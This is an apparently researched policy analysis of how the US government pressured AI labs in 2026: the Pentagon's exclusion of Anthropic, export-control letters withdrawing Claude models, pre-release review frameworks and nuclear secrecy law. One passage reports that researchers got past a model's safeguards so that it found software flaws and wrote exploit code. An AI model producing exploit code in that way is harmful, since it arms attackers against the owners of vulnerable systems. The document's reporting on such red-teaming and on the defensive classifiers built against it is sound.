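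The 27 days between the president's order and the injunction are the best evidence of what a full ban would do. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Defense contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The damage was therefore already spreading beyond military work, as expected from the argument about combined levers. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's executives, and the customers who raised doubts may not have stopped buying.

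The D.C. Circuit's majority doubted that the label had done Anthropic much harm, because the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering to date, according to Adevărul. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price.

The company clearly survived the narrower exclusion, but most of its growth came after Lin suspended the full ban, so that growth is weak evidence of what the ban would have done. No one knows how much faster the company would have grown without the dispute. The morning after the debut, around the time of Michael's interview, the shares were trading about 10 percent below their first close. Newly listed shares often move that much, so it would be a mistake to blame him for the fall. But investors now have to take his views into account, and Anthropic had already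 warned them about the dispute in its prospectus.

### What agreeing cost

OpenAI signed its classified agreement on the day of Trump's order against Anthropic, and signing hurt it too. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw its robotics hardware, resigned over the contract. Three days after signing, OpenAI and the Pentagon added the clauses on domestic surveillance. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements with the Pentagon "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, so his judgment deserves some caution.

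Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired military leaders, former judges and Catholic theologians filed briefs for Anthropic in that case too. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing how AI could cause harm. Employees rarely take a competitor's side in court against their own employer's customer. The briefs don't show how many of their colleagues agreed, but a lab that competes for a small number of researchers has to take such objections seriously.

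Customers can impose a cost too. OpenAI's original Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million. If a subscriber pays $20 a month, or $240 a year, OpenAI would lose the same amount if about 833,000 subscribers left for a year:

$200,000,000 ÷ $240 ≈ 833,000

That would be a small share of ChatGPT's users. Subscribers who cancel in anger may come back after a month, whereas a government exclusion can last indefinitely. Consumers also decide individually, so they are unlikely to impose a loss as large as the one Anthropic feared.

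### Why Google got off lightly in 2018

Google had given up military work eight years earlier without any comparable penalty. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against its part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage program, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following year, and it then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* traces Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military and NATO now use, to that project. Google still won a share of the Pentagon's large cloud program in 2022.

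Google stopped doing one job, so the Pentagon only had to find someone else to do it. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying Claude with limits on its use, and those limits still applied when a contractor built the model into other software. This difference explains part of the Pentagon's anger but not the penalty, because Anthropic had also offered to leave and help with the transition, which is roughly what Google did.

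The military also had more to lose in 2026. Maven was a young project when Google announced its departure, while Claude was already being used in classified work, including active operations. And in 2018 the Pentagon had no rule that every AI contract must allow any lawful use. Once Hegseth made that rule, an exception for Anthropic could have led other labs to ask for one.

The law had changed too, since Congress didn't pass the statute behind section 4713 until December 2018. But section 3252 already existed in an earlier form, and officials didn't use it against Google. Donald Trump was president both times, but his second administration was much more willing to use government power against particular companies.

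### What other labs can learn from one refusal

One test of state control is whether officials go after a lab's other business when it refuses a request. They plainly did here. Within a day of Anthropic's public refusal, Hegseth tried to order the company's other customers to leave, which an ordinary customer can't do. Officials punished Anthropic severely but couldn't set its policy. The company kept both limits, its board and its public product, and a court removed the broadest penalties within a month.

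A smaller lab might not have held out. Suppose Fernhill, the fictional lab from earlier sections, has revenue of $10 billion, of which government agencies bring in $80 million and companies that do defense work bring in $1.5 billion. If those companies stop buying until an appeals court rules, and the ruling takes 210 days, as it did in Washington, Fernhill loses about $860 million even if it wins:

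$1.5 billion × 210 ÷ 365 ≈ $0.86 billion

That is more than ten times what agencies pay it in a year. Anthropic had fast-growing sales, wealthy shareholders and a model that parts of the government, reportedly including the NSA, still wanted. Fernhill's directors might reasonably decide that the principle wasn't worth the risk, and nobody outside the company would learn that they had considered refusing.

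It is hard to measure how much the episode frightened other labs. xAI and OpenAI made their classified agreements in February, before Hegseth's formal designations. Google signed in April and reportedly accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, perhaps out of fear. But it may simply have wanted the business, and Hegseth had claimed in February that no other vendor shared Anthropic's concerns.

Public disputes are also a biased sample of refusals. If a lab quietly declined a request and officials let the matter drop, there would be no lawsuit and probably no news story. Refusing may therefore usually do a lab much less harm than it did Anthropic. It is just as hard to know how many labs comply without complaint.

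The next lab to refuse would also face different rules. NSPM-11 now directs officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Officials can also rely on the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of section 4713, unless the full court overturns it. They could remove a lab that refuses from the military supply chain without posting angrily about it, and the lab would then have much less evidence of retaliation to show a judge than Anthropic had.

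## State powers over labs that need no classified contract

Two episodes in June 2026 help test whether officials need a classified contract to direct a lab. An order under export law forced Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already excluded, to withdraw two models. OpenAI, which had a classified agreement with the Pentagon, held back a new model at the White House's request.

### The letter of 12 June

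Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access either model.

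For most export controls, a company checks whether its product is on a published list and whether the destination requires a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, can bypass the list by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that certain exports now need a license. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

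The letter covered sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign persons inside the United States. Anthropic could apply for individual licenses. The requirement had no end date, and Anthropic risked criminal and civil penalties if it ignored the letter (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*). The stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

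American citizens and permanent residents were not foreign persons, so they could have kept using the models in the United States. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer on a work visa in Boston needed a license just as an engineer in Paris did. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains.

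Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, including any who had helped build the models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

None of this depended on a government contract. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic in March and announced in mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers' models, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). The government had little military business left to withhold from Anthropic, but it could still stop the company from selling its newest product to anyone.

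### A disputed flaw

The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, competes with it and is one of its main suppliers of computing power. The researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make the model identify flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make the model work as a cyber weapon. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and used export law only after it refused. Anthropic called the bypass minor. It tested eight other models, including two from OpenAI and one Chinese model, and reported that all eight could write the same exploit code.

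Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had based the letter on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it weakens the case for a worldwide ban, although strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap. The government hasn't published the evaluation, so outsiders mainly have Anthropic's side of the technical argument.

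### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

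The second letter left the license requirement for Fable 5 in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign researchers could use the version with fewer safeguards without a license but still needed one for Fable 5. Officials may have considered a closed group of users safer than a public release, but that doesn't explain why the researchers needed a license to work on Fable 5 inside the company.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

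Anthropic also changed the public product, working with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic had its own reason to fix the bypass, but it did so while officials controlled whether it could sell the model.

Even a short ban can cost a lab more than losing its government contracts. Suppose Fernhill, the fictional lab from earlier sections, has revenue of $10 billion a year and earns half of it from its newest model. If a letter takes that model off the market for 18 days, Fernhill could lose about $250 million:

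$10 billion × 50 percent × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ $250 million

The loss would be three times the $80 million that government agencies pay Fernhill in a year. It would be smaller if customers used Fernhill's older models in the meantime, and larger if they decided they could no longer rely on the company.

### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis for the June letter is doubtful. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. Rozenshtein sees this as a sign that House members thought existing law didn't cover it.

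An essay in the Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, compares a model with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers a program's source code, which people can read, but not the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the chance that someone will copy a model by distillation doesn't make every conversation with it an export.

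Commerce has a better case on some narrower points. The weights are plausibly controlled technology, so the department could more easily justify restricting foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein also thinks that certain answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as technology. But the letter went beyond weights and dangerous answers. It relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, yet it required a license for every foreign person, including those using the model for ordinary purposes.

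In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before identifying an emerging technology for control. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licenses, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter, so Commerce could shut down a product with fewer checks than it would need to license a sale.

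Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. The legal doubts made little practical difference to Anthropic, because it could not safely ignore the letter while seeking a court ruling, and a negotiated settlement was likely to bring the models back sooner than a final judgment.

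### A voluntary preview

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which seemed to rule out this kind of control. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a way of reviewing powerful models before release.

The order provides for a classified process to measure how good models are at hacking. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab isn't guaranteed to see the tests or learn why its model was classed as covered.

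Under the voluntary part of the order, developers can:

- ask the government whether a model is covered;
- give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners;
- work with officials to choose those partners.

A rejected draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. A lab that also wants its partners to test the model for a few weeks would therefore have to wait longer before selling it to the public.

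A White House official later said that the order bars mandatory licensing of AI models, but the text states only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes such a requirement. A later section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Commerce could therefore impose a license requirement under export law without contradicting the order's wording, though the requirement plainly contradicted the impression the order gave. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export law the administration's "fastest and least answerable instrument".

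Labs can decline the preview, but they now have reason to fear the consequences. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler answered that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the order's process. Anthropic has even less freedom to decline, since Commerce could restore the controls if the company stopped cooperating. Anthropic has promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to help with tests, and a significant amount of computing power.

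### The unpublished framework

In early August, officials met the leading AI companies at the White House to settle how the reviews would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to the framework but that the administration doesn't plan to publish it. The article relies partly on an unnamed person familiar with the briefing, so its details are less certain than those in the order.

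The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Under it, labs should submit a model when it is nearly ready for release. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, which spares their developers a delay. Some of them would still prefer to be included, because customers might favor competitors' models that look government-approved.

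During the review, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Nolan quotes Axios's report that "employees would be limited from accessing models". She takes this to mean the lab's own staff, which would give the government some control over how a lab uses its model internally before release. Researchers could lose their best programming tool for up to a month, and safety staff might have less time to study the model. But the phrase could also refer to government employees who handle the submitted copy. The order requires protections against insiders who might misuse the access labs provide. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right without the text.

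### Approval of customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a similar review before the framework existed. The Information reported that on 24 June Sam Altman told staff the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In a memo the next day he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Quartz (2026) reports that the request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy, and cites a Bloomberg report that there would be 20 partners at first.

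OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public, saying in a statement quoted by Mayer Brown that it had told the government about the partners' participation. When OpenAI prepared to release the model to everyone in July, a White House official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

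Altman's memo is probably the more accurate account, because the employees arranging access would soon have noticed if it was wrong. But he did have some reason to blame the government for an unpopular delay. It's also possible that officials had no formal veto but OpenAI refused to add any customer they disliked. A customer who was turned away might not have known whom to challenge. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky*, the nursing-home case, a decision could count as the government's own if officials forced it on OpenAI, but not if they merely approved it.

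The two labs had very different relations with the Pentagon, so their treatment in June is a rough test of how much a classified contract matters.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relations with the Pentagon | Excluded since March | Classified agreement since February |
| How officials acted | License requirement under export law | Request from two White House offices |
| Penalty for ignoring it | Criminal and civil | None announced |
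| Who could use the new model | Nobody for two weeks, then approved institutions (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 partners at first |
| General release | 1 July (Fable 5) | 9 July |

Neither OpenAI's Pentagon contract nor Anthropic's exclusion kept the government from intervening. Officials treated OpenAI more gently, but not necessarily because of its contract. OpenAI had been discussing the release with them since before Anthropic lost its models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It had also just seen what officials could do to a lab they considered uncooperative. Two companies are too few to separate these explanations.

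### What a lab needs to take part

The executive order doesn't require a lab to have cleared staff or a secure room. In principle a lab could give officials access to its model and never see anything classified, but it would then know little about how the government had judged the model.

Suppose the NSA tells Fernhill only that its new model is covered. Fernhill's engineers don't know which hacking tasks put the model over the threshold, so they can't tell whether a small change would bring it back under or whether one of the tests was faulty. To discuss the results, Fernhill needs engineers with the right clearances and a need to know, and either its own secure room or an invitation to a government site.

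A lab without cleared staff can't get them quickly. A Top Secret clearance recently took 243 days on average, so an engineer whose case began on the first day of a 30-day review would get an answer about seven months after the review ended. A lab that already does classified work can send someone the same week. The reviews give labs a new reason to want cleared staff, even if they don't want to sell to the Pentagon.

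### Nuclear secrets that nobody classified

Another general law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, could affect a lab without contracts even more. Ordinarily, information becomes classified only if an authorized official decides it should be and the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. Under the Act, however, a category of information called Restricted Data is secret unless officials have declassified it. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and some information about nuclear energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Energy Department has long claimed that this applies even to information that private people work out for themselves.

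In 1979 the government invoked the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and said he had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily barred publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the act can constitutionally silence someone who discovers a secret independently.

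A capable model could put a lab in Morland's position. If a model combined published physics into a correct and still secret detail of a weapon's design, its answer could be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen. The engineer who asked the question might not realize this. She couldn't look up the right answer, and an official couldn't confirm it without revealing the secret. The lab would need cleared government experts to find out whether its model was dangerous.

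In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude in a classified environment to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The NNSA and Anthropic later developed a classifier to separate harmful nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. The NNSA supplied warning signs to look for, and Anthropic tested the classifier on invented conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests and said it was already using the classifier on Claude's traffic.

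Testing Claude for nuclear risk is an example of government help that a lab can't replace, but such help can stop for unrelated reasons. The public record doesn't show whether the NNSA's stop-work orders in early 2026 interrupted the testing. If they did, a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons may have made it harder to find out whether a public model could help someone build a nuclear bomb.

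The act could also support much stronger control. Suppose testers found that Fernhill's model reliably produced secret design details once someone removed its filters. A government lawyer might argue that the weights contained Restricted Data. Anyone who handled them would then need a clearance, which would exclude the 120 of Fernhill's 300 core researchers who aren't American citizens. The government could ask a court to stop Fernhill from releasing the weights. Anyone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for up to ten years.

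No court has accepted this argument about a model's weights. Fernhill could reply that the weights are billions of numbers a model uses to compute many kinds of answers, not a document about bombs. It could also invoke the right to free speech. The *Progressive* case suggests that the government would have trouble keeping a secret once several other developers' models could produce it. But Fernhill would take a large risk by releasing the weights before making these arguments.

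### Does the power depend on classified work?

The June letter is strong evidence that the government's power over a lab doesn't depend on a classified contract. The government controlled who could use a lab's main product for 18 days, influenced how its safeguards changed, and obtained promises about future models, even though the Pentagon refused to buy from that lab. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't depend on a contract either, nor does the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use in February. If Fernhill gave up every classified contract, it would escape the pressure that comes with contracts and clearances, but these laws would still apply to it.

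The June letter went to one company, and Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This weakens the objection that general laws apply to everyone and so don't amount to control of any particular company. Statisticians use roughly that rule to decide which companies belong to the public sector. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that a lab now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. That seems fairly accurate as a prediction of how labs will behave, but it is too broad as a statement of law, since the executive order creates no such requirement.

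Others worry more about officials using the power in secret than about where it comes from. In an essay for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials evaluate models and demand information from their makers. The European powers are set out publicly in Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, while the American threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot see the criteria. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to give the job to civilian officials, told Fortune that AI oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

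This criticism fits the review framework better than it fits the June letter. The letter was confidential but apparently not classified, and Bloomberg published it four days after Anthropic received it. Anthropic could therefore examine the Amazon report, run the same test on other companies' models and publish what it found. More than 80 security experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Public argument may have helped shorten the ban, although Anthropic also changed its safeguards and accepted conditions.

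If the next dispute begins with a classified benchmark, a lab will find it much harder to respond this way. Suppose an NSA test shows that Fernhill's model can break into a type of power-station controller. Fernhill's cleared engineers think the test was unrealistic, but they can't describe it to their uncleared colleagues, ask outside experts to repeat it or explain the disagreement to customers. They can only argue with the officials who ran the test. If those officials then asked Commerce to send a letter, the public would learn little more than that Fernhill had withdrawn a model for national security reasons.

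Some of the secrecy is justified, because a published test could show attackers what to look for and let labs train their models to pass it. Officials could still publish the framework's procedures, the number of models they review, how long each review takes and how often a lab disagrees with the result. They could also let a lab take its objection to a cleared reviewer outside the agency that ran the test. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is transparent and applies equally to every developer. Congress has not passed such a law. A lab that turns down classified work would still be subject to the current arrangement, and fewer people would be allowed to know why officials had acted against it.
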